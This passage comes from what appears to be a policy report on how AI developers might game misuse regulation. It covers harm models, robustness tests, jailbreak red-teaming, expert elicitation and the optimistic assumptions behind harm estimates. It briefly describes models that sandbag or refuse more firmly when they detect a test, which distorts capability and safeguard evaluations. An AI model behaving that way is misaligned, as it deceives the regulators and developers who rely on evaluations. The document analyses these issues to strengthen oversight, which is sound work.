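# Gaming harm models and gaming robustness tests in AI misuse regulation

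## Harm targets, robustness targets and what it means to game them

AI misuse happens when a person uses an AI system to do harm, for instance to write malware or get help with a biological weapon. Developers try to prevent it with misuse safeguards, which the UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems* defines as technical interventions that stop users from eliciting harmful information or actions. Typical safeguards are training a model to refuse, running a classifier that blocks dangerous requests or answers, and banning accounts. A regulator who wants these safeguards to work can write the rule in broadly two ways.

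Under a *harm target*, a developer about to release a capable chatbot must show that the expected harm from misuse, after safeguards, stays below a stated level. Under a *robustness target*, the developer must show that the safeguards perform at a stated level against attacks, for example that no more than one attempt in a hundred gets a harmful answer.

The developer can *game* either rule, which means meeting its target without achieving the reduction in risk that the rule is meant to secure. Suppose the first harm estimate is twice the limit. The estimate is proportional to the number of people who try to misuse the chatbot, and that number is a guess. The team halves it, and the estimate falls to the limit, although neither the chatbot nor the people who want to abuse it have changed. Or suppose the regulator tests safeguards with a fixed set of 500 attack prompts. The developer trains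 its classifier on those prompts and on close copies until nearly all of them fail, but an attacker whose wording falls outside the set gets an answer as easily as before.

### The terms

Every harm target relies on a *harm model*, a calculation that estimates harm from assumptions about attackers, capabilities and safeguards. It usually estimates *uplift*, which is the harm expected with the AI system available minus the harm expected without it. The harm expected without the system is subtracted because someone who could have found instructions for an attack in a library gains little by getting them from a chatbot.

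Robustness targets depend on tests. A *jailbreak* is an input that gets a model to give help its safeguards should block, and a universal jailbreak works across a wide range of harmful requests. A *red team* attacks a system to find its weaknesses before real attackers use them. It can report an *attack success rate*, the share of attempts that obtain a harmful answer, or an *evasion time*, the time an attacker needs to get a given number of harmful requests answered. The two measures can give quite different impressions. If each attempt takes a minute, attempts are independent and nobody bans the account, a success rate of 1 per cent, which sounds strict, means an attacker waits 100 minutes on average for a harmful answer.

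How much a test reveals depends on where the attacks come from. An *adaptive attack* is designed or adjusted by the attacker to beat the particular defence. *Held-out attacks* are ones the developer has not seen and so could not have trained on. Safeguards are *overfitted* if they do much better on the tested attacks than on others a real attacker could use.

### What the regulator cannot see alone

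In both examples the regulator would have had trouble noticing anything, because the developer holds most of the relevant information, including the version of the model without safeguards, logs of user requests, and the record of which attacks were used in training. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way to comply with the EU's AI Act. Under its safety chapter, reproduced in full on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, a developer gives the AI Office (the EU body that supervises these models) its assumptions about how people will use the model, the results of its risk modelling, and a comparison of the risk with and without safeguards. The developer also supplies at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and more if the office asks. All of this comes from the developer, though outside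 evaluators normally add their own tests.

A similar division of labour appears in the *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a stated setting. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual sequence, familiar from nuclear power and aviation, in which the developer writes the case, a reviewer checks it, and a decision-maker such as a regulator acts on it. Buhl and colleagues see this as beneficial because it draws on the developer's expertise and lets the developer choose methods that suit the system. That freedom to choose methods also makes gaming possible. The paper also reports the criticism that safety cases can give false assurance, since an adequate one is hard to produce and review.

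More disclosure helps only if somebody can read it. In their closing statement, the chairs who led the drafting of the EU safety chapter backed expanding the AI Office's safety unit to 100 staff and complained that nobody there had the job of scanning the frontier of AI development. Outsiders see even less, because developers have to publish only summaries of their reports, and only under limited conditions, as Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET, 2025) points out.

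### Goodhart's law

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart remarked, about monetary policy, that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once somebody uses it for control. Keith Hoskin later reformulated the remark and Marilyn Strathern popularised it, according to *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025). Most people now know it as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

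In *What's Measured Is What Matters*, a study of targets in the English health service, Bevan and Hood (2006) attribute gaming to people changing their behaviour when they know that their own data will be used to control them. One of their examples comes from the 2005 election campaign, when a voter told Tony Blair that general practitioners had a target to see patients within 48 hours, and that many local health bodies therefore refused to book appointments further ahead. The appointments met the target, but patients who wanted to see the doctor the following week could not book in advance.

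The estimate behind a harm target is informative mainly while nobody has a stake in the result. Once a limit depends on it, those affected can shift the estimate by adjusting any uncertain assumption. A robustness target relies on the pass rate on a sample of attacks, which is informative while the sample resembles attacks in the world, but training on the sample makes it unrepresentative.

*The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarises a taxonomy of Goodhart's law by David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant, in which a proxy can fail because it only approximates the goal, because its relation to the goal changes at extreme values, because it does not cause the goal, or because somebody sets out to game it. The halved guess is an example of missing causation, since changing the estimate does not change the harm. The overfitted classifier looks more like a failure at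 extreme values. The difference between a pass rate of 60 per cent and one of 90 probably reflects a difference in real robustness, but a rise from 99 to 100 after heavy training on the same prompts may not.

Gaming might also make misuse worse. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of the law, in which over-optimising the measure is useless for the goal, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. They prove that which form applies depends on the tail of the distribution of the discrepancy between goal and measure, that is, on how common very large gaps are. Misuse may have long tails, since one successful attack could do more damage than all the others together, but this is a guess and not part of their proof. The strong form could occur if a developer with a good test score opens the product to more users, or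 moves engineers from monitoring real traffic to improving the score.

A milder effect, which involves no trickery, is that targets give producers who exceed them a reason to slip back towards them. Bevan and Hood describe this effect in the Soviet Union and elsewhere. A developer whose safeguards beat a robustness target by a wide margin has the same reason to loosen them, because strict safeguards cost money and sometimes turn away legitimate customers.

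### Four cases that look alike

When a guess about attackers is halved, the lower number may be right, so the change by itself proves nothing. If the lower number is wrong, there are at least four possible explanations, and the regulator sees the same compliant figure in each case.

The developer may have made an honest error, since good data on would-be attackers are scarce and even a careful analyst can pick a figure that is too low. If the errors are honest, though, we would expect some estimates to be too high as well, unless everyone is relying on the same bad data.

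Motivated optimism is harder to identify. People settle each doubtful question in the way that lets the product ship, without anyone lying. CSET notes that companies had almost universally left their acceptable risk thresholds undefined in 2025, and that commercial interests might easily get in the way of caution. Ten small choices in the same direction can shift an estimate a great deal, though each may be defensible on its own.

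Deliberate gaming means using a lower harm estimate to meet the limit while knowing that it is less plausible, or training a model on the regulator's attacks while knowing that the resulting robustness will not extend to other attacks. Strictly speaking, only this is gaming. Establishing it requires evidence of strategy, such as discarded higher estimates with a note on why the team dropped them. Test prompts in the training data are weaker evidence because they can end up there by accident.

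The last case concerns the model itself. Some models behave differently when they recognise a test. The EU Code's glossary lists this under deception, with the example of a model that detects an evaluation and under-performs, and signatories have to use testing methods that minimise the risk of such "sandbagging". If a model does badly on a test of dangerous skills that it in fact has, the harm estimate comes out too low. If it refuses more firmly whenever a prompt looks like a test, the safeguards come out too strong. The developer may know nothing about it and be as misled as the regulator. (A developer who trained the model to do this would be back in deliberate gaming.)

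Bevan and Hood sort health-care providers by motive in a similar way, from "saints" who report their own failures, through "honest triers" and "reactive gamers", to "rational maniacs" who manipulate data to hide what they do. They conclude that a controller who does not know the mix cannot tell from a met target whether all is well or whether the provider has neglected what nobody measures, met the target without serving its purpose, or falsified the figures. The mix can also shift, because honest providers who see others benefit from gaming learn that honesty puts them at a disadvantage.

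The distinction between gaming and honest mistakes matters a lot for penalties. Fining a developer for an honest mistake punishes it for writing its assumptions down clearly and encourages others to be vague. The EU Code already takes motive into account in one rule, which allows a developer to deliver its full report up to 15 business days late only if the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith.

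The distinction hardly matters for risk. The honest triers in Bevan and Hood's study include the Bristol Royal Infirmary, whose children's heart surgery unit had very high mortality in the 1990s, although it did not try to hide the evidence and the official inquiry found no bad people and no wilful harm. Weak safeguards are likewise just as easy for an attacker to get past whatever led the developer to overrate them, so a regulator has grounds to demand a correction before it has worked out whom to blame.

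### Where the two kinds of requirement appear today

The EU Code contains both harm targets and robustness targets. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025) lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the signatories, with xAI signing only the safety chapter. CSET reports that Meta declined to sign. The parts relevant to misuse are Commitments 2 to 5.

Commitment 2 requires signatories to identify systemic risks. They must always consider chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, cyber offence, harmful manipulation and loss of control over the model, along with any other systemic risks they find, and write scenarios of how each could come about. Under Commitment 3 they evaluate the model, gather outside information, model the pathways to harm, estimate its probability and severity, and monitor the model after release. The estimate may be a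 probability distribution or a single word such as "moderate".

Under Commitment 4, signatories go ahead with a model only if its risk is acceptable. They define measurable risk tiers, normally in terms of what the model can do, and explain why staying within them keeps risk acceptable. They also add a safety margin that allows for weak testing, the past accuracy of similar assessments and safeguards that attackers get around. Commitment 5 then requires safeguards that are "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", with jailbreaking as one of the examples. So Commitments 2 to 4 amount to something like a harm target and Commitment 5 to a robustness target, but neither target specifies the limit.

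The Code leaves the developer to set these criteria. CSET sees some protection in requiring the developer to do so beforehand, because it then cannot flexibly adjust its tolerance ahead of a release. That protection is limited. The developer may have until two weeks before the model reaches the market to confirm the framework containing the criteria, and a signatory may revise the framework later if it logs the change and gives the AI Office the new version within five business days. These rules let the regulator see when the criteria change, which has some value, but they don't prevent the change.

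On the robustness side the fullest official guidance comes from Britain, where the institute has no regulation to enforce and can only recommend. The AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* sets out five steps:

1. State what the safeguards must achieve, against which attackers and on what assumptions.
2. List the safeguards, which may keep attackers out of the system, stop those who get in from obtaining harmful help, or maintain the other safeguards over time.
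3. Document the evidence that they work, such as red-team results, and use third parties to gather or assess it.
4. Plan regular reassessment, since new jailbreaks keep appearing.
5. Decide whether the evidence and the plan together justify the claim made at the start.

Here too, the developer writes the claim it will later judge itself against, though the institute sees value in outside reviewers criticising the justification. The AI Security Institute's later *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* connects the two kinds of target. It describes a safety case in which red-team results on the effort needed to evade safeguards go into an "uplift model", which estimates how far that effort deters real misuse. This connection makes it possible to interpret a test score in terms of harm, but it also means that an inflated score distorts the harm estimate.

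The EU Code sets no numerical limit on expected harm or attack success. Numbers do appear in and around it, such as the 10^25 operations of training computation above which the AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk, but they don't limit either quantity. CSET's summary of the duties in Article 55 of the Act includes no such limit either. China's standard for generative AI services, by contrast, appears to require minimum refusal rates on test questions, which would be a simple numerical robustness target.

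A target without a number is less definite, so developers have less to game, but it is also harder to fail. A developer that sets its own limit can choose a lenient one instead of distorting its estimate, and a rating of "moderate" is hard to prove wrong.

A numerical harm target would be hard to check against experience. Buhl and colleagues give an illustrative target under which a system is unacceptable if its probability of causing an event with at least 1,000 deaths is 10^-7 or more per year. A system at that threshold would cause one such event every ten million years on average. A system a thousand times more dangerous would average one every ten thousand years, and would very likely cause none during its commercial life. A regulator could not learn from experience which of the two it had approved, so it would have to judge the developer's compliance entirely by the harm model.

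## How a misuse harm estimate is calculated and where optimism can enter

A regulator who must judge compliance by a harm model needs to know what goes into one. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) builds one for a hypothetical developer whose AI assistant could help people cause large-scale harm if it had no safeguards. Three of the six authors come from the AI Security Institute, whose guidance on red-team results relies on this kind of model. The paper calls its model a toy with highly uncertain parameters, but it states its assumptions, so readers can check them for optimism.

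The attackers in the model are novices, meaning people with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend. An effort counts as an attempt if the novice works on it for more than two weeks. The developer estimates how likely a novice is to succeed after a given amount of time in three situations: with no AI assistant, with an assistant that answers everything, and with the released assistant, including its safeguards. The calculation needs seven inputs.

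| Input | Meaning | Who supplies it |
|---|---|---|
| a | Expected number of attempts per year | Threat-modelling experts |
| D | Expected damage per successful attempt | Threat-modelling experts |
| T | Time an attacker invests, which varies from person to person with density f(t) | Threat-modelling experts |
| p_none(t) | Chance of success after time t with no AI assistant | Threat-modelling experts |
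| p_pre(t) | The same chance with an assistant that has no safeguards | The experts, using tests of the model's dangerous capabilities |
| Q | Harmful requests a novice makes per unit of time to that assistant | The experts, using the same tests |
| E(r) | Evasion time, the total time needed to get r requests past the safeguards | A red team |

Only the evasion time comes from attacks on the safeguards. To measure it, experts write a set of representative harmful requests and red-teamers try to get them answered, in any order they like, while the developer records how long it takes. A separate red team works out how much time a banned user loses in getting a new account, and the developer adds that on and extends the results into a smooth curve. (The time comes out too long if the safeguards are overfitted to the red team's methods.)

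The experts derive p_pre and Q from tests of what the model can do, and the results can be too low because of sandbagging or half-hearted testing. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) expect that uncertainty about this would outweigh every other uncertainty in the risk models if analysts included it explicitly. The experts have to estimate a, D, T and p_none from whatever they know about attackers.

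### From attempts to expected harm

Risk in this model is expected damage per year. Without the assistant it equals the number of attempts, times the damage per success, times the chance of success averaged over how long different attackers keep going:

R_none = a × D × ∫ p_none(t) f(t) dt

With the safeguarded assistant only the success curve changes:

R_post = a × D × ∫ p_post(t) f(t) dt

Uplift is the difference between them:

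U = R_post − R_none

(The paper prints p_pre in the formula for R_none. That must be a slip, because the paper defines R_none as the risk with no assistant deployed, and the printed version would make uplift negative for any safeguard that works.)

Nobody observes p_post directly. Clymer and colleagues obtain it by shifting the curve for the unsafeguarded assistant:

p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)

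Suppose a novice needs answers to 60 harmful requests and makes ten a week. Without safeguards, that takes six weeks. If getting the requests past the safeguards takes another four weeks, the novice has the same chance of success after ten weeks as he would have had after six without them. In this model, safeguards delay an attack but never make it impossible, so they reduce harm only because some people give up before they get through.

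### Six assumptions

The calculation also depends on six assumptions. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that some are false, but think a developer can make all six conservative, meaning likely to overstate the risk.

1. Novices succeed only if they spend at least the two weeks that qualify as an attempt.
2. The number of attempts per year is fixed, and they occur evenly over time.
3. Each attempt is independent of the others.
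4. The assistant affects risk only through the time an attempt takes.
5. Novices make the same requests in the same order as they would without safeguards, and simply spend longer on them.
6. Novices aim to get a fixed number of requests answered each day and gain little from any more.

Assumption 4 keeps a and D the same with and without the assistant, so the model leaves out people who try only because the assistant exists and attacks that do more damage because of its advice. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) models nine kinds of cyberattack and lets AI change the number of attackers, the attempts each one makes, the chance of success and the damage. All four contributed to the increase in risk, in proportions that varied by kind of attack. The figures are tentative, but they suggest that a model that lets AI change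 only one of these factors will often give too low an estimate.

Assumption 3 is doubtful because attackers share their methods. If one of them publishes a universal jailbreak, evasion time falls for everyone at once. Clymer and colleagues respond by having the red team keep working after release and giving the developer a month to correct any deployment whose risk is on course to exceed the limit. In their simulation of a sudden universal jailbreak, risk takes about three months to cross the limit, so a month is quick enough. But that result depends on the example's inputs, including attempts that take a long time, and on the assumption that a public jailbreak doesn't lead more people to attempt misuse. They acknowledge that a month would be too slow if the jailbreak let somebody cause large-scale harm within days.

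In the written safety case, the developer has to show that the six assumptions are conservative and that the experts chose conservative values for the inputs. For both claims, the evidence a reviewer would have to rely on is listed as "expert assessment".

### A worked example

The numbers that follow are invented and serve only to show how the formula behaves.

Let the time attackers invest follow an exponential distribution with a mean of m weeks, so that many give up early and a few carry on for a long time. Let the chance of success after t weeks be

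p(t) = 0.1 × (1 − exp(−t/k))

which climbs towards a ceiling of 10 per cent, quickly if k is small and slowly if it is large. Set k at 190 weeks without AI and 30 weeks with it. The safeguards cost an attacker d weeks before the first useful answer and nothing after that, as when somebody spends weeks looking for a universal jailbreak and then uses it freely. The request rate Q then drops out.

Averaged over all attackers, the chance of success is 0.1 × m/(m + 190) without AI and 0.1 × m/(m + 30) with an unsafeguarded assistant. A delay of d weeks leaves only a share exp(−d/m) of attackers still trying. An exponential distribution has no memory, so those who remain have as much time ahead of them, on average, as everyone had at the start. Uplift is therefore

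U = a × D × 0.1 × [exp(−d/m) × m/(m + 30) − m/(m + 190)]

If there are five attempts a year, 1,000 deaths per success, a mean persistence of ten weeks and a delay of five weeks, expected deaths are 25 a year without AI, 125 with an unsafeguarded assistant and about 76 with the safeguarded one. Uplift is therefore about 51, or one extra successful attack roughly every 20 years. In this example, the regulator's limit is 10.

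| Change | a | m (weeks) | d (weeks) | Uplift (deaths a year) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 10 | 5 | 51 |
| Fewer attempts | 2 | 10 | 5 | 20 |
| Less persistent attackers | 5 | 6 | 5 | 21 |
| Fewer attempts and less persistent attackers | 2 | 6 | 5 | 8 |
| Stronger safeguards | 5 | 10 | 12.7 | 10 |

An analyst could argue for both of the new guesses. Most of the people behind the five attempts may be fantasists who will never start, and a frustrated novice may quit after six weeks rather than ten. Either change alone leaves the estimate at about twice the limit. Together they bring it to about 8, and the developer complies without changing its safeguards. If the original guesses were right, real uplift is still 51. To reach the limit through safeguards alone, the developer would need safeguards that delay attackers for 12.7 weeks, about two and a half times as long as the current ones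 do.

Attackers' persistence has an especially large effect on the estimate because it enters the formula twice. Attackers who give up sooner are less likely to succeed, with or without AI, and they are also easier to deter. If mean persistence is ten weeks, 61 per cent of attackers outlast a five-week delay, but if it is six weeks, only 43 per cent do. A lower guess about persistence therefore makes the same safeguards look more effective.

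A higher estimate of the risk without AI lowers the estimated uplift, so a developer subject to a limit on uplift benefits from a high estimate. Suppose the analyst decides that novices can already learn a lot from libraries and search engines, and lowers k without AI from 190 weeks to 90. Expected deaths with the assistant stay at 76, but the baseline doubles to 50, and uplift falls from 51 to about 26.

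Several modest changes can together lower the estimate sharply. For example, changing each of six inputs (attempts, damage, persistence, delay, and the two values of k) by a quarter in the favourable direction reduces it from 51 to about 6. A regulator would therefore want to see how the estimate changes when several inputs change together.

Assuming that AI doesn't affect the number of attempts can also understate harm. If the assistant's existence leads to one more attempt a year, six instead of five, uplift rises from 51 to about 66.

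The curve-shifting formula can also understate uplift, because it makes every attacker wait out the delay, including those who would do better to ignore the assistant and work from other sources. In the example, uplift falls below zero once the delay exceeds about 16 weeks, which would mean that releasing the assistant saved lives. A more careful version gives each attacker whichever chance of success is higher, with the assistant or without. Uplift in the starting case then rises slightly, from 51 to about 54, and the optimistic guesses still give a figure just under the limit, at 9.8. But the delay needed to reach 10 through safeguards alone rises from 12.7 weeks to about 18.4, so the simpler formula lets the developer meet the limit with almost six weeks less delay.

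Some reductions in an estimate are legitimate. Clymer and colleagues warn that evaluations can be too conservative, raising false alarms and burdening companies needlessly, and they list refinements that make the estimate less conservative but take more work. For instance, their red-teamers may pick the easiest requests first, which a real attacker cannot do. A developer could assign the requests in the order an attacker would need them, which would probably increase evasion time.

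### Which attackers and pathways count

Every input so far describes one kind of attacker on one route to harm. Before estimating these inputs, someone has to choose which attackers and routes to model, and any they leave out add nothing to the total.

In Clymer and colleagues' safety case, the developer claims that the assistant can raise risk above the limit only by helping novices along a single pathway. The evidence is again expert judgement, here about the results of capability tests. The calculation leaves out skilled, well-funded groups. That may be right if such groups gain little from a chatbot, but the developer should have to show this.

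An estimate of misuse harm can depend heavily on which attackers it counts. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025), a report for the research organisation GovAI, covers individuals or very small groups who might start an epidemic. Righetti divides potential attackers into about 150,000 people with doctorates in laboratory biology, 20 million with science or engineering degrees, and 200 million others. For each group, he estimates what share could make a virus and what share would try in a given year, both today and with AI systems that coach people through laboratory work and planning. Multiplying his central values gives the expected number of attempts by people able to carry them out. With AI coaching, this number doubles among the biologists, about a fifth of whom already had the skills, and rises about 22-fold among the science and engineering graduates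 and about 20-fold among everyone else. An analyst who counted only trained biologists, on the plausible assumption that nobody else could make a virus, would miss nearly all of the increase.

Righetti also explicitly excludes anthrax and biological attacks by states, which need separate analysis, so his total does not cover all biological misuse.

In their method paper, Murray and colleagues, most of them at the organisation SaferAI, count 560 possible combinations of attacker, target and attack type for cyberattacks. They model nine of these in their cyber study. They favour scenarios that have been common in the past, remove near-duplicates and unrealistic scenarios, such as hobbyist hackers attacking critical infrastructure, and keep only those where they expect AI to make a noticeable difference.

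The rules are sensible, and experts reviewed the choices, but the rules favour kinds of attack that have already happened, as Murray and colleagues admit. AI might matter most where it makes an unrealistic attack realistic. If nobody currently attempts an attack, the baseline number of attackers is zero, and multiplying it by any factor for AI assistance still gives zero. The analyst has to invent an absolute number, which is much harder to defend than a percentage increase, so it is always tempting to leave the scenario out. Murray and colleagues defend their selection by arguing that new kinds of attack were probably a small part of the risk over the following 12 months, but this defence gets weaker the longer a developer uses the same list.

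The choice of scenario matters more when the limit applies to total harm. The method paper proposes that analysts work out how a modelled scenario relates to the wider category it represents, then scale the limit down to match. Under a regulator's limit of 10 deaths a year from all misuse, the scenario's limit is 5 if the developer says it accounts for half of the risk, and 2.5 if the developer says a quarter. The estimate of 8 in the worked example would exceed both, and it passes only if the scenario accounts for more than four-fifths of the risk. Murray and colleagues found that scenarios detailed enough to estimate covered less of the total risk than a decision-maker would want.

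### Average harm or the chance of catastrophe

The formula yields an average, which can be the same for very different dangers. If one AI system leads to an attack that kills 1,000 people once in 20 years, and another leads to an attack that kills a million once in 20,000 years, both cause an average of 50 deaths a year. The first system would fail a rule that capped the yearly chance of an attack with at least 1,000 deaths at 1 per cent, and the second would pass. The results would be reversed if the rule capped the yearly chance of at least 100,000 deaths at one in 100,000. A developer that is allowed to choose its own measure of harm can therefore pick one that its product passes.

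Averages are also hard to estimate when damage has a fat tail, meaning that rare, enormous events account for much of the total. Murray and colleagues expect damage from cyberattacks to follow this pattern. Experts in their study gave a best guess and a plausible range for the average damage, which is hard to do by intuition if the average depends on events nobody has seen. The method paper concludes that the approach probably underestimates total risk where tails are fat, and recommends modelling extreme events separately. The cyber study adds that decision-makers may prefer to know the probability that harm exceeds a given amount.

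Part of the difficulty comes from the curve that the analysts fit to the answers. For quantities such as damage they use a PERT distribution, which has a lowest value, a most likely value, a highest value and no probability outside them. Its mean is

(lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an attack would kill at least 100 people, most likely 500 and at most 3,000. The mean is 850. If the maximum is raised to 30,000 and the other two numbers stay the same, the mean becomes 5,350. The harm estimate is proportional to the damage per success, so it would rise more than sixfold because of a change in the number that experts know least about. An optimist could therefore lower the estimate by calling the worst case unrealistic, without disputing the most likely outcome.

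A harm estimate also depends on the unit used. Clymer and colleagues leave open whether to count deaths or money, and Murray and colleagues convert all cyber harm to dollars, although they note that attacks on infrastructure could kill. The exchange rate between deaths and dollars can change a limit substantially. Righetti treats 12,000 expected deaths a year as equivalent to about $100 billion, or roughly $8 million per death. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts how likely various AI risks were to end in catastrophe, defined as, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. At Righetti's rate, a million deaths would equal over $8 trillion, about 80 times the survey's financial threshold.

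Using the definition of catastrophe in Saeri and colleagues' study, an expert panel put the chance of catastrophe from AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks above 10 per cent over five years, even with practical mitigations. Saeri and colleagues present this as a summary of what the experts believe, not as a calibrated frequency. They also warn that their thresholds for different kinds of harm may not be equivalent and that small changes in wording could shift the results.

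### Which experts to ask

Attackers rarely publish their failures, and victims often keep attacks quiet, so analysts turn to expert elicitation, a structured way of collecting numerical estimates from people who know the field. Murray and colleagues use a procedure called IDEA. Each expert first works alone, giving a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and a level of confidence that the true value lies within that range. The group then discusses the estimates and the reasoning behind them, and each expert estimates again in private. The analysts fit distributions to the second set of estimates and combine them by repeated sampling.

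Collecting expert estimates is slow. For a single scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies, each expert had to make 50 estimates and give reasons for them. The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity specialists, and nine accepted. The nine agreed fairly well about probabilities but much less about quantities such as the number of attackers, and their disagreement about quantities grew when they considered more capable AI. One expert apparently overlooked the no-AI baseline they had been shown and gave a figure for AI-assisted attacks that was a third of it.

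Several forecasts of biological risk have been published, and their medians look similar. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) surveyed 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity. Their median estimate of the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths was 0.3 per cent, rising to 1.5 per cent if language models gained certain capabilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. Righetti's own report covers only attacks by lone individuals and very small groups, and he estimates a rise from 0.15 to 1.0 per cent a year. Six experts and five "superforecasters" (people with a record of accurate forecasts) reviewed his report, and their medians for the same two figures were 0.1 and 0.6 per cent.

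The ranges around these medians are very wide. Righetti's central estimate with AI assistance is 14,000 expected deaths a year, but his 90 per cent range runs from 1,200 to 305,000. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to estimate the risk of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. The median was again 0.3 per cent, but a quarter of the respondents said 0.005 per cent or less, and a quarter said 1 per cent or more. A developer could use either of those last two figures as its input and stay within the middle half of a respectable panel's answers, even though they differ by a factor of 200.

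The answer also depends on which kind of expert the developer asks. The same 77 people predicted the outcome of a randomised trial by the non-profit Active Site, in which 153 novices spent eight weeks on laboratory tasks like those needed to reconstruct a virus. Some novices could use only the internet, while others could also use language models, several of which ran without their biosecurity safeguards. The table shows the median forecasts for the share of novices who would complete all three core tasks.

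| Group | Internet only | Internet and language models |
|---|---|---|
| Virology experts | 30% | 40% |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| All 77 respondents | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The difference between the two actual results was not statistically significant. Virologists, who know the laboratory work best, made the least accurate forecasts, and the superforecasters made the most accurate. The groups were small, and Parry and colleagues caution against firm conclusions from one noisy result. The trial also used models from mid-2025, and developers have since released better ones, so it is a poor guide to how much help a novice could get now. But it complicates the idea that a careful regulator should always prefer the more worried experts, because here a developer who picked the panel with the lowest forecasts would have been closer to the actual result.

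Good evidence narrowed the disagreement but did not settle it. Of the 65 respondents who took a second survey after learning the result, 26 lowered their estimate of outbreak risk, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3 to 0.2 per cent. Asked to imagine a later trial in which language models raised the success rate from 5 to 25 per cent, they put the risk at 0.7 per cent. The median respondent therefore thought a fivefold gain in laboratory skill would roughly double the risk, but this conversion from skill to risk is another input that somebody has to guess.

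Experts using similar models have reached opposite conclusions. Righetti cites two pairs of authors who did so, one on nuclear terrorism and the other on laboratory accidents.

### Simulated experts

Because human panels are slow and expensive, Murray and colleagues tried replacing them with a language model. They wrote detailed profiles of five fictional cybersecurity specialists, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer as each of them, and used the results for eight of their nine scenarios. The ransomware scenario also had a human panel, so the two sets of estimates can be compared. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6 per cent of the humans' on average, but their estimates of AI's effect on quantities were often lower, by up to 70 per cent. The model multiplies these estimates together, which compounds the gaps, and the humans' estimate of the increase in total risk was sometimes more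 than ten times that of the simulated experts.

The humans could be the ones in error, since there is no record of real attacks to check either group against. Still, Murray and colleagues think the simulated panels may systematically underestimate total risk, and they advise against basing decisions on the exact figures.

In two scenarios, espionage by top-level state hackers and ransomware attacks on large companies, their results showed less expected harm with current AI than without AI. The simulated experts had argued that AI tools could mislead such skilled attackers and get in their way. But they had also given narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline, which had a long upper tail, and cutting off that tail lowered the mean. Such false precision can lower a harm estimate even when the best guess doesn't change.

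Human review offers some protection. One cybersecurity expert checked all the simulated values for implausible ones. In another test, described in the method paper, researchers sent a reviewer 12 probabilities with the reasons for each, having falsified three of the probabilities and their reasons. He objected to all three. This is encouraging, but the test involved only one reviewer and three errors, which may have been cruder than a series of slightly optimistic guesses. The cyber study also lists the risk that reviewers who receive a finished model will anchor on its numbers.

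Simulated panels also make it easier for a developer to replace a result it dislikes. Murray and colleagues had no product to defend, and nothing suggests that they repeated the exercise to get a result they preferred. A developer that disliked the judgment of nine human specialists would need weeks to assemble another nine, and the first group might disclose what it had concluded. With a simulated panel, the developer could rewrite the five profiles and repeat the exercise the same afternoon. Unless it had to keep the earlier runs, the regulator would see only the last one.

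## Evidence of optimistic estimates, from AI risk reports to bank capital models

The harm model in the worked example needs a number for every input. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published three long assessments of how people might misuse them to make biological or chemical weapons. In those assessments, some of the same inputs are expert judgements, and others are test results that only approximate what the calculation needs.

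The earliest, Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), explains why. Anthropic applies its stricter AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections when it cannot rule out that a model would significantly help people with a basic scientific education make such weapons. Its policy requires these protections to make the company "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" the model. Anthropic found it difficult to turn this requirement into a quantitative target because there are no real-world statistics on how likely AI is to help somebody build a weapon. It therefore set itself the qualitative test of identifying the most salient and likely paths to a weapon and putting significant obstacles in the way.

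The reason is good, because expert estimates of biological risk vary widely. But under the test, the developer decides which paths are likely and which obstacles are significant. Anthropic interpreted its own policy in the same document in which it argued that it had complied. It acknowledges there that the policy could be read more strictly, as covering unlikely paths too or as requiring safeguards that never fail, but it rejects those readings as disproportionately burdensome.

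### Attackers, numbers and judgements

Anthropic is most concerned about a person or small group without expert training who needs answers to dozens of questions over weeks or months. Such an attacker needs a universal jailbreak that keeps working and doesn't make the answers much worse. The main analysis leaves out people who could learn enough in one short session, although the company says it has no confident view of how likely that is and expects its safeguards to help there too. This omission matters a lot because someone who needs only one session can use a jailbreak even if Anthropic fixes it the next day.

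Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) keeps this attacker and adds a moderately resourced team, perhaps with expert members, that tries to create a new weapon far more damaging than COVID-19. It rates the risk from known weapons as "very low but not negligible" and the risk from new ones as low, with substantial uncertainty. For both, it focuses on biological agents that could cause a pandemic.

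The table compares the inputs of Clymer and colleagues' model with what Anthropic published about known weapons in May 2025 and February 2026. It adds one input that their model lacks, the availability of public jailbreaks.

| Input | What Anthropic gives | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts per year | No figure | Judgement that attempts are rare |
| Damage per success | A comparison with COVID-19, which cost trillions of dollars | Published economic estimates |
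| Time and requests needed | Weeks or months, dozens of requests | Expert judgement |
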